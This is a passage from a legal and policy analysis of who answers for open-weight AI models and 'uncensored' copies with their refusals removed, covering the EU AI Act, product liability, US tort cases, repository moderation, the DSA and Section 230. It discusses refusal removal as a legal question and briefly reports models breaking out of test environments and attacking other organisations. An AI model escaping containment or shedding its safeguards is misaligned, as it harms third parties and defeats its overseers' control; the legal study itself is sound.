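The exemption stops here because openness can replace documentation but doesn't reduce risk. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, safety measures may be harder to put in place after an open release, which makes early notification more important. At least one of the duties, protecting weights from theft, serves little purpose once the developer has published them.

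Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Developers often train a small model on the output of a much larger one, which is called distillation. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model, but they do count the compute used to generate the training text if the developer keeps that text private. A small model could therefore gain a good deal of ability from the larger one and stay below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it.

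Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, finds that the guidelines don't specify who answers for smaller changes and infers that the original provider does. The firm proposes a contract that requires customers to report their changes and allows audits. That suits a company licensing a model to a bank, but not a developer whose weights anyone can download anonymously, and Orrick notes that the developer could lose its open-source exemption by imposing such terms.

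### What Brussels has done with its powers

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets larger fines for banned practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included systems that generate non-consensual sexual images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, and the guidelines do not require them to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately costly.

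The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content. Open-source developers must publish this summary too.

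The safety cases that have drawn most attention involve closed models. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details after their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It was considering formal investigations, which might open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek Newsit report relaying Bloomberg. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information.

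A spokesman had earlier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). A developer can switch off a hosted model. If it has published the weights, it could delete its official page but could not recall the copies. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If he is right, the Commission will rely mostly on corrective orders, its least effective tool against published weights.

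Victims have little part in enforcing developers' duties. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about those duties. Firms that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and the developer's staff can report it anonymously, but someone defrauded by email can do neither.

### Compensation under EU product law

The AI Act does not provide compensation for victims, and the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on national law and *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Unlike the 1985 directive, the new one explicitly names software as a product, and it lists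 AI systems among its examples.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the victim of the fraudulent email has no claim under it, whoever made the model. Someone who took a dangerous mixture of medicines on a model's advice might have a claim.

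Someone harmed by a model's advice would first have to show that the advice came from a defective product. Under the EU's new product liability directive, information is not a product, and the text never mentions model weights. A developer would also cite a 2021 ruling under the old directive, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice, in that case instructions for a horseradish poultice, did not make a newspaper defective. The claimant could answer that under the new directive, designers are expected to prevent hazardous behaviour by a product's algorithms, and that a chatbot composing advice for one person is doing more than a newspaper does. The claimant has the stronger argument where a finished chatbot gave the answer. A bare file of weights, which does nothing until someone loads it into another program, is a harder case.

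If the model was an uncensored copy, the developer has a further defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, and the refusals were there at release. The claimant would reply that the refusals were defective from the start because anyone could remove them. The claimant could also rely on the rule that, if a product is defective, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Developers have known for years that refusals can be removed, which weakens another defence open to manufacturers, that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

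The dispute then depends on what safety the public is entitled to expect. Given Hossain and colleagues' results, a court might well decide that nobody can expect an open-weight model's refusals to survive deliberate alteration. The claimant would have a stronger argument by pointing to something the developer could have done, such as filtering the training data, where that would have helped.

The directive applies to products placed on the market, meaning first made available, after 9 December 2026. A model first published in 2025 is probably outside it, though a court might be asked whether a copy downloaded in 2027 is a new product. Claims also depend on the national laws that member states must pass to implement the directive by the same date. In May 2026, *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) described these laws as still pending and predicted differences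 between countries in matters such as evidence and psychological harm. Germany's justice ministry had published a draft in September 2025. Where a country is late, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

### When do free weights count as commercial?

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity". If a firm builds that software into a product it sells, the firm is liable for defects in the software and the original author is not. For example, a company that sells a fraud-training program built on a volunteer's model is liable for defects in both the model and its own code.

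Most widely used open weights come from companies such as Alibaba and Meta, which give the files away and make money elsewhere. The directive gives grounds both for and against treating this as commercial supply. It defines supply on the market as commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and gives sponsorship campaigns as an example of free supply with a business character. But it also says that putting free software on an open repository does not normally count as supply on the market, and the only clear signs of commerce it gives are a price and the use of personal data for purposes other than improving the software.

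| Who publishes the weights | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist or a university, for free | Excluded |
| A non-profit, for free | Excluded, unless the supply is part of a commercial activity |
| A company that charges for the model or collects users' personal data in return | Covered |
| A company that gives the weights away and sells a hosted version | Unsettled |

Other EU laws give some guidance on the last row, but they conflict. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software, it is a sign of commercial activity if a maker provides a free platform and earns money from other services through it. Under the Commission's AI Act guidelines, optional paid services offered beside a free model do not count against it. Neither settles the point, and the Commission says its guidelines apply only to the AI Act. The wording about sponsorship seems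 to me a poor fit for research code but a good fit for a company whose free model advertises its cloud business, so such a company would be unwise to count on the exclusion.

A restrictive licence could remove the exclusion. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024) shows that the directive and the AI Act define free and open source software in nearly the same words, both requiring that users can freely use, modify and redistribute it. A model whose licence forbids commercial use does not meet that definition, whoever publishes it.

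### Suing a developer in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law made by judges. No American court appears to have decided whether the developer of an open-weight model is liable for what someone did with an altered copy, so older cases about other products are the best guide. Suppose a man downloads an uncensored copy of a published model, uses its answers to build a bomb and injures a passer-by, who sues the original developer for negligence and defective design.

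The passer-by must first persuade the court that the model is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher and lost, because a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court has reviewed this early ruling. It is also weak support for suing a developer that only published a file, because the claim against Google rested on its alleged part in building the app.

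The next question is whether the developer owed the passer-by a duty of care. Courts are cautious about finding one when a criminal the defendant does not control directly caused the harm. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained guns no general duty of care in their marketing, because the link between maker and victim was too remote. A developer of open weights would argue that it knows even less than a gun maker about who its users are.

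The third step is alteration, on which the states differ. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was hurt by a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court found for the manufacturer and said that foreseeability did not matter when someone had deliberately bypassed a safety feature. The case closely resembles one in which somebody has removed a model's refusals. But in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court allowed claims where the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. An open-weight developer would struggle there, since the industry knows that people remove refusals, and OpenAI assumed in its own pre-release tests that they would.

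New York leaves open a claim for failure to warn. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court accepted that the maker of a meat grinder might have to warn people of the danger of using it without its guard, even if it was not responsible for the guard's removal. That rule helps a worker who finds the guard missing, but it would do little for the passer-by, because the man who built the bomb already knew that his copy of the model did not refuse requests.

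The passer-by must then show that the developer is liable even though the man committed the crime. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, the building's owner sued the makers of the fertiliser chemicals in the bomb, arguing that they could have made the chemicals harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the makers had no duty to prevent this misuse and that their products were not the legal cause of the damage. The counter-argument is that, under an old principle of negligence, a crime does not excuse conduct that was careless because it risked that crime. This argument would be strongest against a developer that published the weights after its own tests had shown that an altered model gave real help with weapons.

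Many states also require the claimant to describe a practical safer design. Training a model to resist alteration is a weak candidate, and filtering the training data is a stronger one, but mainly for subjects such as biological weapons. The passer-by could argue that the safer design was to keep the weights private, but courts rarely accept that a whole type of product should not exist.

The last step, factual causation, may be the hardest. The passer-by must show that the bombing would probably not have happened without the model. This is the marginal-risk question applied to one person, and the evidence would be on the man's laptop, if he kept it.

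Scholars disagree mostly about what to do with these obstacles. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey for the research organisation RAND, concludes that developers who skip the industry's leading safety practices could face substantial liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued the same year in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence law is not enough. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The passer-by would then not have to prove carelessness, but would still have to show a link between the model and the bomb.

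### State laws on frontier models

California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold and more than Llama 3.1 405B used. The law has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, as an open release does. A developer of a covered model must publish a report on a new model before releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, so the passer-by could not sue under this law, but breaking its own published framework would count against a developer in a negligence case.

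New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law and also has no general exemption for open models, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that proposed to protect frontier developers from liability for the worst harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. For a publisher of open weights, such protection would matter more than another reporting duty, because it would rule out negligence claims for the most damaging incidents.

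### What a licence can forbid

Developers can also attach conditions to the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids using them for violence, fraud and many other purposes, and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Its policy for recent versions also forbids removing safety measures, so publishing an uncensored copy of one of them breaches the licence. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict use, so removing the refusals from those models does not breach it.

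The more a licence forbids, the less likely it is to count as open source under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that ban commercial use, forbid redistribution or limit the number of users, and Llama's 700-million-user clause looks like such a limit. The guidelines do allow specific safety terms that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if those terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Orrick points out that nobody has defined which terms would pass. A ban on weapons development probably would, but a ban on removing refusals is more doubtful because the guidelines also require that anyone be free to alter the model.

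The use restrictions in a model's licence may be hard to enforce. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), found that model makers had suspended some accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and they doubt that the terms would hold up. Ordinary open-source licences can be enforced because copyright protects code, and an American appeals court confirmed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that breaking their conditions can be infringement. Weights have no human author in the usual sense, so copyright may not protect them. A developer would then have only a contract claim, which is hard to bring against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

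Even an enforceable licence would not protect the developer from every claim. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. In an American negligence case, a clear ban on the misuse would help the developer argue that it had taken some care, but a jury might ask why it had never tried to enforce the ban.

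## Who answers for altered copies, and for hosting them?

A developer facing a claim over an uncensored copy will blame the modifier who removed the refusals. A victim who cannot find the modifier will probably pursue the repository that hosted the file. The EU has a test for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties, but hardly anyone who removes refusals comes close to meeting it. In both the EU and the United States, repositories are largely free to delete uncensored models but seldom legally required to.

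### The one-third line

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the altered version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

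For a model with 8 billion weights that took 10^24 FLOP to train, the line is:

10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a modifier retrains it on a million tokens, about as much text as ten novels. By the formula in the guidelines, that takes:

6 × 8 × 10^9 weights × 10^6 tokens = 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP

This is about seven million times below the threshold. Some ways of removing refusals involve hardly any training and would use even less compute. Putting dangerous knowledge back into a filtered model with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP on a model of this size, which is still roughly 23,000 times below the threshold.

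The number of weights appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the test is effectively whether the modifier used a third as much text as the developer did. A modifier who can neither find nor estimate the original model's training compute instead uses a third of the general threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other.

| Original model | What the modifier knows about its training | Line in FLOP | Text needed to reach it |
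|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, no systemic risk | It took 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 | About 7 trillion tokens |
| 8 billion weights, no systemic risk | Nothing | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 700 billion tokens |
| 405 billion weights, systemic risk | It took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 5 trillion tokens |
| 405 billion weights, systemic risk | Nothing | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 1.4 trillion tokens |

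The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. That is plausible for large companies. Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, an academic article from December 2025, that training after pretraining may have made up 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1.

For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that someone blends in. Read literally, this could oddly make a hobbyist a provider for averaging two such models on a rented server in an afternoon, without training anything.

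### Do missing refusals change the systemic risk?

The compute threshold is only indicative, so someone who modifies a model with far less compute might still become a provider if removing its refusals significantly changed its systemic risk. The Commission's wording gives this reading some support, because it lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, which would be pointless if one could never change without the other.

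Other parts of the text support the opposite reading. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and removing refusals leaves a model's capabilities largely unchanged. The Commission also refuses to let a developer escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk. It is therefore hard to argue that removing safeguards creates the risk. A supporter of the wider reading could reply that developers in this category must then reduce the risk, that safeguards count towards that, and that a modifier who removes them undoes the reduction.

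The European Commission probably takes the narrower reading. In its *General FAQ*, it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the only example it gives is crossing the one-third line. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. The question hardly matters for a model that fits on a laptop, because such a model is normally already far below the systemic-risk threshold.

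*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre that does not represent its position, proposes measuring how far a model's behaviour has changed, as an alternative to measuring compute. A regulator could compare the two versions' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. The choice would decide whether uncensored copies count as new models. Arditi's tests, described earlier, showed little change in general ability, so a comparison of scores might show almost nothing. A comparison of answers would show a large change if some of the questions were ones the original refuses. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold, and they doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of retraining will change a model.

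### When nobody is the provider

Hacker and Holweg give an example of the gap this leaves. An organisation uses little compute to retrain a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The organisation is not a provider, and the original provider did not do the retraining, so nobody has to test the result or reduce its risks.

They would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a check of likely consequences. Anyone whose alteration introduces a major risk would become a provider, however little compute it took, and they say disabling the weights responsible for refusals would typically qualify. They argue by analogy with the AI Act's rule on modifying high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Their test follows risk more closely than the Commission's, but it is harder to apply because a small firm can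 estimate FLOP more easily than it can test for major risks. Uncensored models are among the easier cases because the modifier usually advertises the change.

The law firm Orrick thinks the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, except when the modifier releases the model under its own name or trademark. Uncensored copies generally appear under the modifier's account name, so this exception could cover most of them. It would also cover everyone who publishes a small, harmless adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's promise to spare them.

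Becoming a provider would change little for most modifiers, because their duties would cover only the modification. For a free and open-source copy of an ordinary model, they would have only the two duties connected with copyright, limited to the added training text. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude hobbyists. Provider status would matter most for the largest models, where the modifier would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

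### Suing the modifier

The EU's new product liability directive treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want "substantial" to mean the same here as in the AI Act. If courts agreed and also adopted the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines, almost every modifier would escape liability. Courts are not obliged to adopt it, because the guidelines do not extend to liability law.

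Where product-safety rules set no threshold, the directive treats a modification as substantial if it raises the risk and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Removing refusals clearly raises the risk, but a careful developer foresees that change, as OpenAI did when it tested an altered version of its own model. A court that read the words strictly might then decide that the modification was not substantial, and the developer's care would protect the person who made it.

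Hobbyists who publish for free are mostly outside the directive, so the rule would mainly affect businesses, such as the chatbot company that commissioned its own uncensored model. Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing liability by checking whether the original model also produces the harmful output. If it does not do so in a statistically significant number of cases, the modifier alone is liable. If both the original and the alteration contributed, both parties may be liable for the whole. The original developers could still be liable under this test, since the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's study complied with about a fifth of the requests.

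The test is harder to apply when the answer is wrong as well as unwelcome. Suppose the original model refuses to discuss mixing two medicines, and the altered copy produces a false answer that the mixture is safe. The modifier removed the refusal, but the error came from the developer's training. Under the directive, a modifier is not liable for a defect in a part it did not alter, so the modifier and the developer would blame each other.

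A fraud victim with a purely financial loss would have to rely on national tort law, which generally requires proof of carelessness. In the United States, a modifier could not use the defence that someone else had altered the product, but the claimant would still face the same problems of duty and causation as in a claim against the developer. In practice, modifiers are hard to find because most are individuals publishing under account names. Many would also have no money to pay compensation.

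### What one repository forbids

Hugging Face, one of the largest repositories, bans sexual material involving minors and illegal content, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms. The company can delete files and suspend accounts, and uploaders can appeal. ConductAtlas (2026) also quotes the company as reserving the right to act against other kinds of content as the technology changes. The policy appears to contain no rule against removing a model's refusals.

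One of Hugging Face's rules could still affect uncensored models. Before uploading, users must take steps to reduce the risk that their content could help someone generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. In November 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms to include this rule after the regulator raised concerns, and that the company must now enforce the terms or face action itself. eSafety (2026) also lists duties to provide a way to report material, respond promptly, and have systems that deter people from storing such material on the service.

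Applied strictly, the rule would be awkward for anyone publishing an uncensored model, because the original model's refusals were a step that reduced this risk and the modifier has removed them. A modifier could comply by keeping refusals on these two subjects, but the two altered models that Tech Against Terrorism tested refused few or none of its questions, which suggests that some modifiers do not keep them.

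Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository entry opens a public discussion, which may deter a victim who does not want attention. When Transformer asked about image tools for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Hugging Face's head of communications said staff were always working to identify content that broke its guidelines. She did not answer follow-up questions about whether the company searched for such material or waited for reports.

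The best evidence on enforcement concerns image generators. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) examined "Spaces", small programs that users build and Hugging Face runs on its own site. About 73% of the monitored requests were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise a person. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of filtering their output. The researchers concentrated on popular image-editing tools, so the figures do not describe the whole site, and they do not directly apply to language models. But Hugging Face could add a filter to a program on its own site, which it cannot do for a file on someone's laptop. A senator on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company on 30 July to ask what review these tools had gone through before they became public.

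In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported on a less consistent decision. If repositories police models more strictly, governments and politicians will probably ask for removals too.

### Hosts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in full effect since February 2024, applies to repositories that serve users in the EU, wherever they are based. A host is not liable for illegal material that users store with it unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything it stores. The host must give people a way to report illegal material, and a report that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge.

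Most complaints about uncensored language models would fail because the models are not illegal. The DSA relies on other EU and national laws to define what is illegal, and no EU law generally forbids publishing a model that doesn't refuse. A model that will write a phishing email is still a lawful file for a repository to host. There are exceptions. For example, a 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise supplying software designed or adapted primarily for certain hacking offences, if the supplier intends someone to use it for them. That might cover a model its maker had trained and advertised for writing malware.

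The one-third line also affects repositories. If a modifier were a provider and had ignored its duties, a complainant could argue that the file did not comply with EU law and that the repository should remove it. Hardly any modifier is a provider, so that argument is rarely available.

A repository can still ban uncensored models in its own terms. Under the DSA, it would have to state the rule clearly, apply it with regard for users' rights, including freedom of expression, and give reasons when it removes something. A developer whose licence forbids removing a model's refusals could also ask the repository to remove an altered copy, but the request would be weak because it is doubtful that the developer holds copyright in the weights.

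The European Commission said it was examining the AI Forensics findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act, MLex reported. The Commission's direct powers under the DSA mostly cover platforms it has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face does not appear to be one of them, so a national regulator would normally take the lead.

### Section 230 and text that a model generates

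In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks most civil claims that treat an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. It also protects services that remove material in good faith, but it does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

A repository has a strong defense under Section 230 when a modifier uploads altered weights, because the weights are information from somebody else. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people who had lost cryptocurrency to a fake app sued Apple for offering it in the App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked most of their claims, but not those based on Apple's own statements about the store's safety, which failed for other reasons. A repository that boasted about its moderation would run a similar risk of claims that Section 230 does not block.

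The repository's immunity may be weaker if a court treats the weights as a product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a woman injured by an exploding laptop battery to sue Amazon because her claim concerned Amazon's part in selling the battery and did not depend on anything posted on the site. But a site that gives files away looks much less like a seller than Amazon does.

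When someone runs a downloaded model on a laptop, the repository neither writes nor publishes the answer, so a victim could sue it only for hosting the file. Liability is harder to settle when the model runs on the repository's own site. Section 230 protects a site from liability for information that others provide, but it treats anyone even partly responsible for creating information as a source of it. One argument for immunity is that a user wrote the prompt and another user built the program. Another is that courts have protected automatic processing before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Google over a misleading excerpt that its search software had assembled from a web page.

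The argument against immunity is stronger. A search excerpt repeats words that somebody else published, but a language model can compose a false accusation that nobody has made. For this reason, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that the immunity would not cover AI-generated text. His remark does not bind any court, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question.

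In a 2013 case about Google's automatic search suggestions, Germany's highest civil court ruled that Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but had to prevent further violations once someone had told it about a defamatory one. Hacker and Holweg think this rule could extend to language models. The rule would suit a program that runs on a repository's site, where the company can fix the fault for everyone. With a downloadable file, the company can only stop further downloads.

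### Acting against the repackagers

A repository that wanted to reduce the supply of uncensored models would find few good targets for deletion. Compressed copies outlast the originals, so 10a Labs call the few accounts that make most of the copies the narrowest point in the chain. But if a repository deleted every copy from the three largest accounts, 3,959 would remain, an average of more than one per original, although unevenly spread.

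One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. 10a Labs says that copies of these models still circulate elsewhere, but does not count them or explain whether the site or the owner removed the account. Someone could check how many of the 936 remain available and how long replacements took to appear.

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, another model-sharing site announced a ban on image models that imitate real people. Its users organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The site's notice to uploaders helped them do this, so removing models without warning might work better.

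Closing the big repackaging accounts would also affect people who have no interest in uncensored models. Uncensored models make up about 1.4% of the third-largest account's output, so closing it would also remove the other 98.6%. (10a Labs give the uncensored share as 6%, which does not match their totals.) Another of the five largest repackagers is a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers, and 45% of its output is uncensored models. People with ordinary laptops rely on such conversions. 10a Labs acknowledge that action at the repackaging stage would affect commercial and hobbyist users alike, whatever their intentions.

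Removing individual files is slower than closing accounts, but fairer. A repository could delete models built for crime and require uploaders to keep refusals on child sexual abuse and terrorism, without closing accounts used mostly for other purposes. Banning general-purpose uncensored models would mainly make them harder to find, which might deter casual users but not determined ones.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

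On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, confirmed that it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, September 2026). The sale does not change the basic rules on hosting, because the DSA and Section 230 protect a host whoever owns it.

Nvidia sells the hardware that people use to run models locally and has campaigned against early restrictions on open models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the repository permissive. But it is also a much richer target for lawsuits and fines, and has more of a reputation to lose. DSA fines can reach 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, which would be far more if regulators counted the parent company's revenue.

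Nvidia also publishes its own open-weight models. Section 230 protects a service only for information that comes from somebody else, so it would be a poor defence for Nvidia's weights on its own repository. If a stranger made an uncensored copy of one of those models and uploaded it there, Nvidia would be both the original developer and the owner of the site hosting it, so it would struggle to argue that someone else was responsible for deleting the copy.

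## When does running a model make you legally responsible for it?

Someone who runs an uncensored model alone at home has almost no duties under AI law, although criminal law still applies to what they make, keep and do. More duties begin when other people use the model, and most of them fall on companies that sell access to the public. Suppose Anna downloads an uncensored text model to her laptop. She uses it alone at first, then shares it with friends. Later her employer installs it for staff and finally sells access to it.

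The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A file of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds the components that let people use it, such as a chat window. A system's provider is whoever develops it and supplies it under their own name, even for free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes, contains these definitions.

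### Alone at home

Anna uses the model to write crime fiction and ask about her health. This is personal use, so she is not a deployer, and a separate clause exempts private individuals like her from deployers' obligations. EU data protection law has a similar exception for household activity, so she can save chats that mention her neighbours.

The AI Act's exception covers deployers but not providers. Anna is probably not a provider, because a provider acts under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone running a model on a private laptop. A strict reader might still call her one for connecting the model to a chat window, since the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use".

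Criminal law has no general exception for private use. In England, a fraudster who uses the model to write a fake bank email can commit an offence before sending it. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article for use in fraud, and electronic data counts as an article. A saved draft is enough if its owner intends to use it for fraud, so a manager who saves the same email for staff training commits no offence.

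Keeping some kinds of text can be a crime even if the owner doesn't plan to act on it. The UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to make or keep, without a reasonable excuse, a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. A saved answer about explosives could count as such a record. In the United States, keeping such a text is generally lawful.

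### Child abuse material made at home

American courts are divided on how far the privacy of the home protects someone who uses AI to generate child sexual abuse material. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, allegedly made such images with an image generator on his own laptop. Federal prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child. Prosecutors accept that the images show no real child.

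On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the possession charge against Steven Anderegg was unconstitutional in his case. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), relies on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state cannot punish someone just for having obscene material at home. In 1990 the Court allowed states to punish home possession of abuse images of real children, because buying and keeping them supports the abuse. But *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) held that this reason does not apply when no real child is involved.

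The government argued that offenders use such images to groom children, that the images make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that investigators can no longer tell generated images from real ones. The appeals court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give new guidance because generated images are now so realistic.

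The ruling gives limited protection. The other three charges remain, and the appeals court did not consider whether the Constitution protects making such images at home. Someone who runs a generator has usually made the images they possess, so a production charge could remove most of the protection. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and the government could still ask the Supreme Court to review it. It does not cover altered photographs of real children.

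In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a different appeals court upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, although the images showed no real child. The two decisions do not directly conflict, because receiving is a separate offence from possessing. With a local model, nobody sends the user the image, so prosecutors may have to charge the user with producing or possessing it.

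The federal law in both cases covers only images, not text. But an older federal obscenity law can apply to text that someone sends. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), an appeals court upheld convictions that included sending and receiving text-only obscene emails about the sexual abuse of children. Under these decisions, the Constitution would probably protect a user who kept such a story on a laptop, but not one who emailed it.

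UK law makes no exception for the home. Making or possessing a realistic generated image of child abuse is a crime, and a 2009 law also covers cartoons and drawings. In England and Wales, possessing any item that gives advice on sexually abusing children has been a crime since 2015, and this could include a model's saved answer. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, proposed making it a crime to possess an AI tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images.

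Nobody detected the images on Anderegg's laptop as he allegedly made them. Meta reported images sent to a minor's Instagram account, and police traced the sender and searched his home.

### Sharing with friends

Anna connects the laptop to the internet, gives five friends a password and charges them nothing. This is not a commercial activity, so under the AI Act she has not placed the system on the market. Her friends use it privately, so they are not deployers. But if one of them, a freelance translator, starts using the model for clients, he becomes a deployer, and Anna has arguably put the system into service by supplying it to him. She might not know he is doing this, and no authority is likely to pursue her for it.

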